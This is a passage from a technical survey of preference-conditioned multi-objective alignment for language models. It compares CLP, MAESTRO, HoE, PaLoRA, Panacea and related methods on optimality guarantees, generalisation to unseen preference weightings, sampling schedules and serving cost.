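Wang and colleagues also give an example where combining separate models fails. A prompt has three possible outputs, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and there is no KL penalty. A model trained on one reward always gives the output that is best for that reward, so no mixture of the two models' log-probabilities can produce the third output. Yet the third output is best at equal weights, where it earns 0.75 and the others earn 0.5. When they ran this example, Rewarded Soups also failed to find the best policy, while CLP found it by training at intermediate weightings.

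The example depends on having no penalty, because with one, perfectly optimised endpoints would always be enough. But that guarantee is fragile when the penalty is weak. Suppose β = 0.05 and the starting model gives all three outputs equal probability. The best endpoint models each give the compromise a probability of only 0.7%, but mixing them evenly raises it to 98.7%. If training removed the compromise from both endpoints, each would lose only about 0.0003 on its own penalised objective, which would be very hard to notice. The even mixture would lose 0.216, more than 600 times as much.

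*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* proves a related limit for models trained at different risk levels. If the two endpoint models overlap enough and both give a set of responses very little probability, mixing their logits can't make those responses likely. In the example with β = 0.05, perfect endpoints avoid this limit only because they hardly overlap.

These results are about log-probabilities, whereas most versions of CLP average parameters inside the network. Wang and colleagues consider the analysis instructive because averaging parameters often behaves like averaging outputs. The analysis applies most directly to logit CLP, where averaging the copies of the final layer also averages the logits. However, logit CLP gave the least control in their experiments.

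### Being nearly optimal at every weighting

Lee and colleagues replace Panacea's optimality assumption with a weaker one. Their system, MAESTRO, states the weights in the prompt and keeps shifting training towards the weightings where the model scores lowest. They assume that the same parameter setting can, at every weighting, come within ε of the highest weighted reward that any setting could earn at that weighting. They prove that this setting is then within ε of the best possible worst-case score when an adversary picks the distribution of weightings from a given set. Setting ε = 0 recovers Panacea's first assumption.

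A developer can partly check this condition by training separate models at several weightings and comparing the single model with each. The largest gap is a lower bound on ε. In the Bone Soups example, ε is at least 0.9 for Rewarded Soups, based on its loss at equal weights, and at least 0.53 for CLP, based on its loss at one corner.

Even with a small ε, a model can perform poorly or give a user the wrong trade-off. V*(λ) is the best that the given architecture can do, so an architecture that is poor at every weighting can still have an ε of zero. The guarantee also covers only the weighted sum, so a model can meet it with a point far from the best one on the front. On the straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the best point for a user with λ₁ = 0.51 is (1, 0), but receiving (0, 1) instead lowers the weighted sum by only 0.02. If an objective has zero weight, the model may do needlessly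 badly on it, because improving it would not increase the sum.

Lee and colleagues split ε into a part due to sharing one model and a part due to the KL penalty. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the penalty alone lowers the best policy's reward from 1 to 0.88 at λ₁ = 1. Separately trained models with the same penalty would have the same reduction, so it isn't evidence against sharing one model.

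If no single setting is good for every weighting, the choice of training objective matters. Suppose one candidate model scores 0.1 higher than another for 90% of the sampled weightings and 0.1 lower for the remaining 10%. Its average is 0.08 higher, so training on the average would favor it despite its lower scores on that 10%. MAESTRO's worst-case objective is meant to prevent this. But a model can score low on a weighting even when it is optimal for that weighting. In the two-response example, the best achievable weighted score is 1 at the corners and only 0.5 at equal weights, so the adversary would keep choosing equal weights even after the model had become optimal there.

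On BeaverTails, MAESTRO scored 0.760 at its worst weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.407 for the best competing method, Bone Soups. For humour and helpfulness, the corresponding scores were 1.084 and 0.665. Lee and colleagues also trained 11 separate models, one per weighting, and report that MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded the one formed by these models, though they show this only in plots. Training took 8.95 GPU hours for MAESTRO and 101.94 for the separate models. This is good evidence that one model can cover a two-objective front about as well as separate models can. It isn't evidence for embedding λ in the weights, because MAESTRO takes λ from the prompt.

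The length of the front also affects how hard it is to cover. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way. For helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, they agreed 26.1% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, so improving one usually hurts the other. For a pair of summarisation rewards, they agreed 43.8% of the time. MAESTRO's front for that pair collapsed to a single point, and even the separately trained models spread out only slightly. A narrow front can therefore result from the objectives rather than a weakness in the model.

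### How the weights can move

How λ enters the weights partly determines whether one set of parameters can be near-optimal across the whole Pareto front. The table compares the designs for two objectives. The last column gives the maximum rank of the difference between two users' versions of one weight matrix, based on the ranks used in the main experiments.

| Design | Weights at λ | Path as λ changes | Rank of the difference |
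|---|---|---|---|
| Panacea | W₀ + shared part + s(λ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂v₂ᵀ) | straight | 2 |
| PARM (reward model only) | W₀ + shared part + sB(λ₁M₁ + λ₂M₂)A | straight | 4 |
| LambdaMix | W₀ + c(λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂) | straight | 16 |
| PaLoRA | W + c(λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂), with W trained | straight | twice the adapter rank |
| Rewarded Soups, full CLP | λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ | straight | full |
| Pareto HyperNetwork | h(λ; φ) | can curve | full |
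| COS-DPO | same for all users; λ changes a prefix | prefix can curve | 0 |

Here c is a constant, and the CLP entry holds the KL weight fixed. When the path is straight, moving from one user to another adds a multiple of one fixed matrix. Panacea restricts that matrix to rank 2, while full CLP allows any matrix. A hypernetwork can also change the direction along the path.

In the Bone Soups example, the best x is λ₁ + 3λ₂, but the best y is a nonlinear function of λ, (λ₁ − 4λ₂)/(λ₁ + 4λ₂). At λ = (0.8, 0.2), the best y is 0, while linear interpolation between the two endpoints gives 0.6. A hypernetwork could learn the formula for y, but interpolation can only approximate it.

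A straight path through the weights can produce a curve of scores because the network is non-linear. A more flexible design also doesn't guarantee better results. PARM's reward model did worse when its whole adapter depended on λ than when half was shared. The table therefore shows only what each design could represent, and Panacea's theorem assumes that a design can represent the solutions it needs.

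### The case for several experts

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, argue that training a single set of parameters to handle every weighting creates a bottleneck. In their view, weightings compete with each other just as objectives do, so a model trained on all of them can't match an expert trained for one weighting, such as (0.5, 0.5). They put this more directly in their 2025 preprint of the same title: "A single model can excel at only a limited set of preferences".

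Their alternative, HoE, divides the simplex between specialised adapters:

1. Take existing models that have each been through fine-tuning for one objective, and subtract the base model's weights. Use singular value decomposition to compress each difference into a low-rank adapter.
2. Merge the differences at an intermediate weighting such as (0.5, 0.5), strengthening changes that help all the objectives and weakening those that conflict. Compress the result into another adapter.
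3. Freeze the adapters and train small routers, each for one target weighting. In every layer, a router reads the model's internal state and decides how much of each adapter to use.
4. For a new λ, combine the nearest adapters and routers in proportions that add up to λ. For example, (0.6, 0.4) is an equal mix of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3).

For two objectives, HoE normally uses three adapters and one router. Its adapter mixture depends on the text as well as on λ, unlike the mixtures in every design in the table above. When asked what to say to a friend whose heavy make-up looks clownish, the model opened with a suggestion that drew mainly on the helpfulness adapter, then added a compliment that drew more on the harmlessness and humour adapters.

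Li and colleagues train the routers with a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarisation. When they used a weighted sum instead, the policy often drifted to the edges of the front and training became unstable or collapsed. The two-response example would predict this for a weak KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues, however, found Tchebycheff scalarisation less suitable for RLHF. The smoothing may explain the difference, since the plain version can switch abruptly from one objective to another.

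On Llama 2 7B, HoE's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups and MOD in all seven two-objective comparisons. It also did better than RiC, a model that takes target reward values in its prompt, in five of the seven. HoE came close to the front of separately trained models, which Li and colleagues treat as the upper limit.

PARM is the most relevant comparison because it uses one preference-conditioned reward model for all weightings. Li and colleagues tested both with Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of prompts that neither had been trained on. The table gives reward scores.

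| Priorities | Psoups: untrained / PARM / HoE | HelpSteer2: untrained / PARM / HoE |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.15 / 2.05 / 3.05 | 0.72 / 1.38 / 2.36 |
| Harmless | 0.85 / 1.87 / 2.25 | 0.55 / 1.15 / 1.50 |
| Humorous | −0.83 / 1.46 / 2.03 | −0.51 / 0.78 / 1.96 |
| Helpful and harmless | 0.91 / 1.21 / 1.02 | 0.63 / 0.95 / 0.66 |
| Harmless and humorous | −0.07 / 1.34 / 1.79 | −0.04 / 0.76 / 1.58 |
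| Humorous and helpful | 0.10 / 1.03 / 1.78 | 0.09 / 0.88 / 1.63 |
| All three | 0.32 / 0.86 / 1.03 | 0.17 / 0.72 / 1.01 |

HoE did better on six of the seven requests in each set. It has a built-in advantage on requests with a single priority, because it can use an adapter from a model trained for that priority alone. Shared models are weaker at these corners, where CLP also lost to Rewarded Soups. HoE's leads on the mixed requests are better evidence for its design.

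But HoE did worse than PARM on the combination of helpfulness and harmlessness, the field's standard example of conflicting objectives. On HelpSteer2, it barely improved on the untrained model for that combination, and every other method compared scored higher, including Rewarded Soups at 0.74. Specialised experts evidently don't guarantee good coverage of mixed preferences.

With five equally weighted objectives, HoE averaged 62.1, compared with 61.1 for RiC and 58.2 for Rewarded Soups. The gap between HoE and RiC would probably be larger if a single model were a severe bottleneck. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the number of routers from one to five raised the average by at most 0.8 points at any of the six weightings.

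HoE takes little compute to train if suitable single-objective models already exist. For three objectives, training two routers took 6.4 hours in total on four A100 GPUs. Training the three starting models would add 126 hours, for a total of about 132, compared with 210 for five separately trained models. Generation took 1.23 times as long as with one ordinary model. Because the routers' outputs depend on the text, an operator can't merge the adapters into the base model in advance, which LambdaMix allows.

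### Is sharing really the bottleneck?

HoE is a single system that accepts any λ. A developer could also store a separate adapter for each of 11 weightings, add a rule that picks the nearest one, and call the result a preference-conditioned model. A single model can therefore cover many weightings in principle. With a fixed number of shared parameters, coverage depends on how much those parameters can represent and whether joint training uses them well.

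The existing comparisons don't isolate this. Li and colleagues found a rank of 256 sufficient for their adapters, whereas LambdaMix uses rank 8 and Panacea has only eight shared directions plus one per objective. The baselines in HoE's paper don't include Panacea or CLP. Karouzos and Aletras later found that LambdaMix mostly had a higher hypervolume than HoE on Qwen models and a lower one on Olmo 3 7B, so neither joint nor separate training was consistently better.

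The strongest evidence against a severe bottleneck is that shared models have repeatedly performed about as well as separately trained ones. COS-DPO practically tied with 11 separate models on Alpaca-7B, and Panacea and MAESTRO matched or beat the separate models they were compared with. But the separate models may not have reached their own optimum, as in Panacea's case. These results therefore show that sharing need not reduce performance much at these training budgets, but they don't establish that the shared model has reached the true front.

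A fairer test would give one jointly trained adapter as many parameters as all of HoE's adapters and routers combined, and train both systems until neither improved. If HoE still led at intermediate weightings, that would be good evidence for competition between weightings. If its lead disappeared, the current gaps would mostly reflect adapter size and training time.

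## How well do these models handle weightings never seen in training?

A user may request any point on the preference simplex, such as (0.37, 0.63), but training uses only a finite number of weightings. A preference-conditioned model therefore has to generalise to new weightings as well as to new prompts. Several papers report that their models do this, but "unseen" can mean four things, some much harder than others.

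### Four meanings of "unseen"

An unseen input could be:

- a new point from the training distribution, where training draws weightings from the whole simplex and the test uses values that fall between them
- a point in a region withheld from training, where the model trains with, say, 30% to 70% of the weight on helpfulness and the test asks for 90%
- a vector outside the simplex, such as (8, 0) or (−1, 1)
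- a new objective, where a user asks a model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness to be funny

Some tests use only weightings that appeared in training. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained MO-ODPO, a model that reads the weighting from its prompt. They rounded every training weighting to one decimal place, which leaves 11 possible weightings for two objectives, and tested the model at those same 11.

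| Design | Weightings in training | Weightings in the test | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto HyperNetwork | a fixed grid | a second grid, shifted from the first | points |
| Panacea | random draws, with extra corners | an even grid; vectors multiplied by 8 | points; vectors outside the simplex |
| CLP, LambdaMix, PARM | draws from the simplex | a fixed set across the simplex | points |
| PaLoRA | a planned schedule | an even grid; vectors such as (−1, 1) | points, some in gaps; vectors outside the simplex |
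| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | five risk levels | levels in between | points |
| Compliance2LoRA | no policies, one, all but one, or all | two policies switched off | withheld combinations |
| MO-ODPO | random draws, rounded to 0.1 | the same steps of 0.1 | nothing |
| MAESTRO | draws from a changing distribution | an even grid; another pair of objectives | points; one objective |

New weightings from the training distribution are the easiest case, because nearly every one has a close neighbour in training. Drawing 500 weightings of two objectives uniformly, one for each update in a LambdaMix run, leaves neighbours only 0.002 apart on average. Consistent with this, the Pareto HyperNetwork's hypervolume was almost identical on its training grid and the shifted one.

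*One Model for All* lists generalisation to unseen preferences as one of three main advantages of its method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which trains a single language model as a preference-conditioned policy. Lee and colleagues group MOC with the methods that write the preference vector into the prompt. Its result is therefore evidence about what a model can learn from its input, not about how well generated or mixed model weights generalise.

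A user who requests (8, 0), which lies outside the simplex, has the same priorities as one who requests (1, 0), so an operator can rescale the numbers to sum to one. Panacea's tolerance of such vectors is useful mainly as a sign that its preference directions don't easily damage the rest of the model. But vectors outside the simplex can also break a model. PaLoRA's digit classifier made random predictions when Dimitriadis and colleagues set λ = (−1, −1), which subtracts both adapters.

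### Regions left out of training

None of the main studies of Panacea, CLP, LambdaMix or PARM deliberately trains on one part of the simplex and tests on the rest. Compliance2LoRA comes closest, although its inputs are on/off switches instead of weights. Its model responded in the right direction, but imprecisely, to combinations of switches not seen in training.

Two results discussed earlier also provide rough evidence. Rewarded Soups trains only at the corners of the simplex, so every intermediate weighting is unseen in training, and Wang and colleagues found it weaker at those weightings. The LambdaMix ablation that fixed λ at (0.5, 0.5) trained only at the centre, and the resulting model barely responded to λ. Both cases are extreme, and neither shows what would happen if training left out, say, a fifth of the simplex.

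How the parameters vary with the weighting λ suggests that a model should handle weightings between those seen in training more easily than weightings beyond them. In Panacea and LambdaMix, the parameters move in a straight line as λ changes, so the parameters at any two weightings determine those at all the others. Suppose training covers only helpfulness weightings from 0.4 to 0.6. A weighting of 0 or 1 is then five times as far from the centre as 0.4 or 0.6, so any error in the line's direction has five times the effect there. If training instead covers both ends and omits the middle, the parameters for the omitted weightings lie between parameters that training has already adjusted. A hypernetwork's output need not follow a straight line, so it could be almost anything at weightings the hypernetwork never trained on.

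A clean experiment would train one model without weightings from the middle of the simplex and another without weightings from the ends. It would then test each model on the weightings it had not seen, and compare it with a model trained with the same budget on weightings from the whole simplex.

### Does the error shrink as training samples more weightings?

Zhong and colleagues argue that Panacea should generalise better to unseen preferences than Rewarded Soups. Panacea trains on weightings sampled from the whole simplex, so its error should fall as the number of sampled weightings grows. Rewarded Soups trains only at the corners, and they say its interpolation error "cannot be effectively bounded". They make this argument informally and don't state the conditions it needs.

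The main condition is smoothness. Let e(λ) be the model's shortfall at λ, meaning the difference between the best achievable weighted score and the model's own. Suppose that moving λ by a distance d changes the shortfall by at most L × d. If the nearest weighting in training is at distance h and has a shortfall of ε, then

e(λ) ≤ ε + Lh

With ε = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0.01, the shortfall at the new weighting is at most 0.12. Sampling more weightings reduces h, the part of the error that Zhong and colleagues have in mind. The bound for risk-conditioned models has the same form.

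With linear scalarisation, the weighted score of any fixed policy is linear in λ. The best achievable score is the maximum of these linear functions, so it has no jumps, and it is smooth enough if the rewards are bounded. The model's own score must also be smooth. Panacea's weights change gradually with λ, which rules out jumps but still allows very steep changes. In the car-theft example, most of the change came near one corner. Such a steep change means a large L, which makes the bound weak unless training includes many weightings in the steep region.

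More samples don't necessarily reduce ε. If one direction per objective is too few to represent a good compromise at some weighting, the model will do badly there however often training samples it. Each sample also contributes only one noisy update, which is far from solving the problem at that weighting. The number of samples needed for a given h rises quickly with the number of objectives. For ten objectives, a grid with steps of 0.1 has 92,378 points.

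The claim about Rewarded Soups is too strong as stated. If the method's shortfall is smooth, the same bound applies, with h as the distance to the nearest corner, but h stays fixed however long each endpoint trains. In the two-parameter example from Bone Soups, the shortfall at equal weights is 0.9 even though both endpoints are perfect. With other rewards, the shortfall from averaging could be zero. Broad sampling also doesn't guarantee a better result in practice, since Rewarded Soups had a higher hypervolume than the broadly sampled method when Lee and colleagues compared them on BeaverTails.

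Panacea optimizes average performance over the weightings sampled in training, and this average can hide poor results in a region that is rarely sampled. How well the model serves users whose weightings fall in that region therefore depends on how often training samples it.

### How the sampling distribution shapes the model

Most designs draw λ from a Dirichlet distribution, which favours the corners when its concentration parameter, α, is below 1 and the centre when α is above 1. The table shows the effect for two objectives. Its last column extends the earlier calculation for LambdaMix by dividing the average influence of an adapter's own objective by that of the other objective, which gives (α + 1)/α.

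| α | Draws with λ₁ from 0.25 to 0.75 | Draws within 0.05 of a corner | Own influence ÷ other influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 29% | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2 |
| 5 | 90% | under 0.01% | 1.2 |
| always (0.5, 0.5) | 100% | none | 1 |

Sampling λ near the centre trains the model on compromises between objectives but does little to make it treat users differently, because λ hardly varies and ignoring it barely increases the training loss. Sampling near the corners makes λ matter a great deal but trains the model less on balancing the objectives.

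Gupta and colleagues saw both problems with MO-ODPO. Each training step draws a weighting, writes it into the prompt and has the model produce two responses. Reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update. Unlike COS-DPO, MO-ODPO therefore trains the model on its own responses at intermediate weightings.

The model, a version of PaLM 2, was trained on two tasks. On conversations, where the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness, a model trained with a low α could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the objectives were factual support and overall quality, a high α made the results bunch around a single point. The best values of α were 1.0 for conversations and 0.7 for summaries.

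With suitable values of α, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning and RiC. Another baseline, which trained one model per objective with online DPO and averaged their parameters, scored higher on each single objective but offered worse trade-offs. These results all used the same weightings in training and testing, so they don't show generalisation to new ones.

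The DPO labels may contribute to the sensitivity because, like PARM's labels, they don't record how much better one response is. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.6. The label changes only when the helpfulness weight passes about 0.43, so this pair gets the same label at every weighting from 0.5 to 1. If one response is better on both objectives, λ has no effect on the label. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO with low-rank adapters on Llama 2 7B, and its front stayed collapsed after four passes through the data. They attribute this to their set-up, since the original work used full fine-tuning, a larger model and longer training.

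Wang and colleagues had earlier noticed the same sensitivity in their experiments with CLP. According to Lee and colleagues, the baseline with weights in the prompt was particularly sensitive to the sampling distribution and became more steerable as that distribution narrowed. The width of CLP's own fronts also changed with the distribution. Mixing parameters therefore reduces the sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

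### PaLoRA's schedule from the centre to the edges

Dimitriadis and colleagues replaced random sampling of weightings with a schedule. They point out that two consecutive random draws may both put nearly all the weight on the same task, so the other task gets almost no training and the network drifts away from it. If each draw heavily favors a different task, the network changes abruptly from one update to the next. Drawing several weightings for each batch helps, but they can still cluster together.

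PaLoRA instead starts from M evenly spaced weightings. If λ̃ is one of these and t runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training, the weighting in use at time t is

λᵢ(t) = λ̃ᵢ^(t/Q) / (λ̃₁^(t/Q) + … + λ̃_m^(t/Q))

where Q is a constant that controls the pace. With Q = 1, the weighting that ends at (0.25, 0.75) starts at (0.5, 0.5) and has reached about (0.37, 0.63) halfway through. The idea is to follow the way neural networks usually learn, with general features first and specialised ones later.

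As a side effect, PaLoRA's formula leaves some regions of weightings out of training. Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so a weighting with λ̃ = (0, 1) stays at its corner from the second step onwards. With M = 5 and Q = 1, training covers the two corners and everything from 0.25 to 0.75, but nothing between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. The test weightings 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 fall in these gaps. With M = 3, the only weightings after the first step are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), so eight of the 11 test weightings are new.

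On the overlapping digits, Dimitriadis and colleagues counted how many of the 11 test weightings gave results that no other dominated. PaLoRA maintained a valid front throughout training when it used the schedule. With random sampling, the count fluctuated for both PaMaL and PaLoRA's low-rank adapters. A larger search tried 3, 5, 7 and 9 weightings per batch and varied several other settings. Random sampling sometimes reached a high hypervolume but often left many points dominated. Even spacing was less sensitive to the settings and worked well with few weightings per batch.

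The street-scene results also suggest that three weightings can be enough. With rank-4 adapters, going from M = 3 to M = 5 changed the overlap score from 71.58 to 71.44 and the relative depth error from 43.2 to 41.2. But these averages don't show how the network behaved between the weightings, and image classifiers may be an easy case, because a language model can switch from refusing to answering between two weightings only 0.25 apart.

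### MAESTRO's adversary

To fix a schedule or distribution, the developer must know in advance which weightings need the most training, and Lee and colleagues show that this depends on the objectives. They trained the same prompt-conditioned model on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an assistant, using α = 0.5, 1 and 5. The highest value worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, because the front collapsed. Sampling near the corners restored it.

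The runs with α = 5 also come close to testing withheld regions. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training prompts, each with its own randomly drawn weighting. At α = 5, only about 11 of those weightings would fall within 0.05 of a corner. The model therefore had to extrapolate to the corners almost entirely from weightings nearer the centre, which worked for one pair of objectives but not for the other.

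One possible reason is that some pairs conflict more strongly than others. On this dataset, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked two responses the same way 26.0% of the time, compared with 38.3% for humour and helpfulness and about 44% for the summarisation rewards. Even a small change in λ may change which response training favours when the conflict is strong, while the model may need more extreme weightings before λ makes a noticeable difference when it is weaker. This would also fit Gupta and colleagues' finding that summaries needed a lower α than conversations, but a few pairs of objectives are too few to establish a rule.

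MAESTRO's solution is to adjust the distribution during training. It keeps a separate concentration parameter for each objective, α₁ to α_m, and starts with all of them at 1. Training the language model raises the average weighted reward, while an "adversary" changes the α's to lower it, by shifting the draws towards weightings where the model scores badly:

max over θ, min over α: E_λ∼Dir(α)[ λ₁r₁ + … + λ_mr_m ]

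One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take eight prompts, draw a weighting for each from the current distribution, and have the model answer them.
2. Convert each reward into a number from 0 to 1 that says how it compares with the other rewards for the same objective in the batch.
3. For answer j, add up these numbers using its weighting λⱼ. Call the total Rⱼ and the batch average b.
4. For each objective i, compute gᵢ, the batch average of (Rⱼ − b) × (log λⱼᵢ − average log λᵢ), where the last term is the average under the current distribution.
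5. Replace αᵢ with αᵢ × exp(−ηgᵢ), and keep it between 0.001 and 100. The step size η is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.
6. Take 64 more prompts, draw weightings from the new distribution, and train the language model on the weighted rewards with a KL penalty.

The comparison in step 2 prevents the objective with the largest scores from controlling the adversary. Only the adversary uses these relative scores, and the language model still trains on the original rewards.

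Suppose a simplified batch has four answers. Two use λ = (0.5, 0.5) and have R = 0.4, while one at (0.9, 0.1) and one at (0.1, 0.9) have R = 0.6. With both α's at 1, the average of log λᵢ is −1, and g₁ = g₂ = −0.026. Both α's rise to about 1.0026, which shifts the draws slightly towards the centre, where the low scores were. The α's change slowly. One pass through BeaverTails' 30,000 prompts takes about 469 rounds, and if the pull stayed constant, both α's would end at about 3.3.

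The adversary can target weak weightings only roughly. With two objectives, a Dirichlet distribution can't concentrate on two separate weak weightings inside the simplex, such as 0.25 and 0.75, while avoiding 0.5. The upper limit on α also keeps the draws from concentrating on a single weighting. At α₁ = α₂ = 100, λ₁ still has a standard deviation of 0.035. Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic, not an exact gradient of the objective.

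The adversary also looks for low scores rather than large shortfalls, so it can keep choosing compromises that the model already handles well. Lee and colleagues report that weighted scores were much higher at the corners than near the centre, and that the adversary concentrated on the interior. MAESTRO's good results on humour and helpfulness are therefore puzzling, because fixed sampling near the centre failed there. MAESTRO may have done better because it starts with uniform draws and shifts away from them gradually, so the model learns to respond to λ before the extreme weightings become rare. That would be the reverse of PaLoRA's schedule. A plot of the α's during training would help test this explanation.

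### What MAESTRO achieved

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B with five random seeds. The table shows the hypervolumes on BeaverTails and on summaries of Reddit posts, and the training time for harmlessness and helpfulness. The hypervolumes are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summaries | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.53 |
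| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.78 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO's hypervolume was 12% higher than that of Bone Soups for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 27% higher for humour and helpfulness. Its average weighted score was also the highest on both pairs, at 1.32 and 1.51, compared with 1.12 and 1.23 for Bone Soups. On summarisation, the objectives hardly conflict, so the adversary has little to find. Hypervolumes there were nearly equal, and both Panacea and Bone Soups had higher average weighted scores than MAESTRO.

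The low training time of 8.95 hours comes mostly from training one model for one pass through the data. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups train two models each, and RiC and Panacea used extra stages or passes. The low time is therefore not evidence that adversarial sampling takes less compute than uniform sampling. Adversarial sampling adds eight responses to every 64.

These comparisons also don't isolate the adversary's effect, because MAESTRO differs from the other methods in several ways. The runs with fixed distributions are more informative. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered about the same range as the model trained with α = 5 and scored somewhat better along it. For humour and helpfulness, it did much better than the models trained with any of the three fixed distributions. Lee and colleagues show these results only as plots, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

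The overall ranking seems fairly robust. MAESTRO's front stayed ahead on both datasets when reward models not used in training scored the answers. It was also better than Bone Soups at all three learning rates tested. However, Lee and colleagues left out Bone Soups' extrapolation step because the published code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. Omitting this step may have lowered Bone Soups' scores.

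### A new objective

Lee and colleagues ran the only test in the table with a new objective. They asked a model trained for harmlessness and helpfulness for mixtures of humour and helpfulness, changing only the instructions in the prompt. They also tried the reverse. In both cases, the model's scores covered most of a trade-off front. Before this training, the same prompts had little effect on the model, and the range of its scores was four to five times smaller.

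This suggests that MAESTRO learned something general about following percentages, not just two fixed behaviours. But helpfulness appeared in both pairs, so only half of each request was new. The prompt also described each objective in words. It defined humour, for instance, as a brief, casual answer with quick questions or playful asides, a description Llama 2 could already understand.

Panacea, CLP and LambdaMix can't be tested on a new objective until the developer trains a direction, copy or adapter for it. UniARM and Compliance2LoRA are more flexible in principle, since they compute their weight changes from written descriptions of the objectives or policies. They could accept a new description, but they might not respond to it sensibly.

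### Would adversarial sampling help designs that set weights?

The choice of training weightings clearly affects the result in these designs too. LambdaMix needs a varying λ, Panacea relies on extra samples at the corners, and PaLoRA's fronts were more reliable with planned weightings than with random ones.

Parameters that don't vary with λ also depend on the distribution of training weightings. Lee and colleagues prove that if a policy doesn't depend on λ, training it on many weightings is equivalent to training it on their average. The shared directions in Panacea and the shared half of PARM's adapter roughly fit this case. If an adversary moved the average training weighting from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3), these shared parameters would shift towards the first objective for every user.

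MAESTRO's update uses only the sampled weightings and their scores, so a developer could add it to LambdaMix or CLP without changing the formula. A prompt-conditioned model can process eight weightings in one batch because they are different inputs, but LambdaMix and CLP mix one set of weights for each batch, so they would need eight mixtures. The adversary could instead collect scores over several updates, but the model would change in the meantime.

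Moving the draws towards the centre could also do more harm in these designs. If both α's rose from 1 to 3.3, as in the example, an adapter's own objective would have 1.3 times the influence of the other objective, down from 2 times. The adapters would become more alike, so λ would have less effect. An adversary that maximised the shortfall from the best achievable score at each weighting, instead of minimising the score itself, might avoid this, but it would need an estimate of that best score.

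Lee and colleagues see designs that give the model more capacity as complementary to their sampling method, but they tested the method only with the preference weights in the prompt. One could test whether the two work together by training LambdaMix with uniform, corner-heavy and adversarial sampling on the same budget, then comparing the spans and reversals as well as the hypervolumes.

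## What does it take to serve such a model to many users safely?

The homework service and the lecturer can share one trained model, but each needs slightly different weights. This makes it harder to serve them together, because a server saves time by passing many users' requests through each weight matrix in one batch, which works only if they all use the same matrix. The operator also has to decide which preference weightings users may choose.

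### Merging the adapter or keeping it separate

The simpler method is to merge the adapter for one λ into W₀ in advance. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that this adds no delay. But a merged copy applies the same weighting to every user in the batch, which suits a homework service with enough traffic to fill its own batches. *EdgeLoRA* (2025) reports that requests for the same adapter are relatively rare on shared servers. Most merged copies there would therefore run small batches.

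The alternative is to keep W₀ and the adapter apart and add their outputs. For an input x, a Panacea layer then computes

y = W₀x + U(σ(λ) ⊙ Vᵀx)

where σ(λ) lists the diagonal entries of Σ. With eight shared directions and two objectives, the server does the following:

1. Multiply every input in the batch by W₀.
2. Multiply every input by Vᵀ, which gives ten numbers per input.
3. Multiply each user's ten numbers by that user's diagonal entries.
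4. Multiply the results by U and add them to the output of step 1.

Only step 3 depends on the user, and eight of its ten entries are the same for everyone, so requests with different preferences can share a batch. Suppose two users' inputs both have components of 2 along v₉ and 1 along v₁₀. With the effective strengths from the earlier Panacea example, the preference directions add 0.64u₉ + 0.32u₁₀ for the user at (0.5, 0.5) and 1.024u₉ + 0.128u₁₀ for the user at (0.8, 0.2).

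LambdaMix works the same way if the server stacks its two rank-8 adapters into one set of 16 directions, with λ₁ scaling the first eight directions and λ₂ scaling the other eight.

Full CLP has no thin matrices to separate out. The server could run both copies of each layer and mix their outputs, since W(λ)x = λ₁W₁x + λ₂W₂x. This gives every user the correct output but doubles the arithmetic, which would cancel CLP's speed advantage over DeRA. PARM uses the same large model for everyone but has to run a second model for every token.

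The table compares these options for one 4096 by 4096 matrix and two objectives.

| Method | Extra arithmetic per token | Numbers stored for one more weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Any design, merged | none | 16,777,216 |
| Full CLP, both copies run | 100% | 2 |
| Hypernetwork, rank-8 adapter kept separate | 0.4% | 65,536 |
| LambdaMix, kept separate | 0.8% | 2 |
| Panacea, kept separate | 0.5% | 2 |

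The "2" is λ, which every matrix in the model can reuse. The percentages understate the delay because most of the time in adapter calculations goes to moving data rather than multiplying.

Adapters take little storage compared with the base model. At two bytes per parameter, LambdaMix's adapters for Qwen3.5-9B take up 26 megabytes and those of five fixed specialists take up 66, while the base model takes up about 18 gigabytes. LambdaMix saves more in training, where Karouzos and Aletras used a fifth as many completions for it as for the specialists, and a third as many as for HoE. Even with fewer completions, LambdaMix may not finish training sooner, because the five specialists could train simultaneously on five machines.

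### Evidence from servers with many adapters

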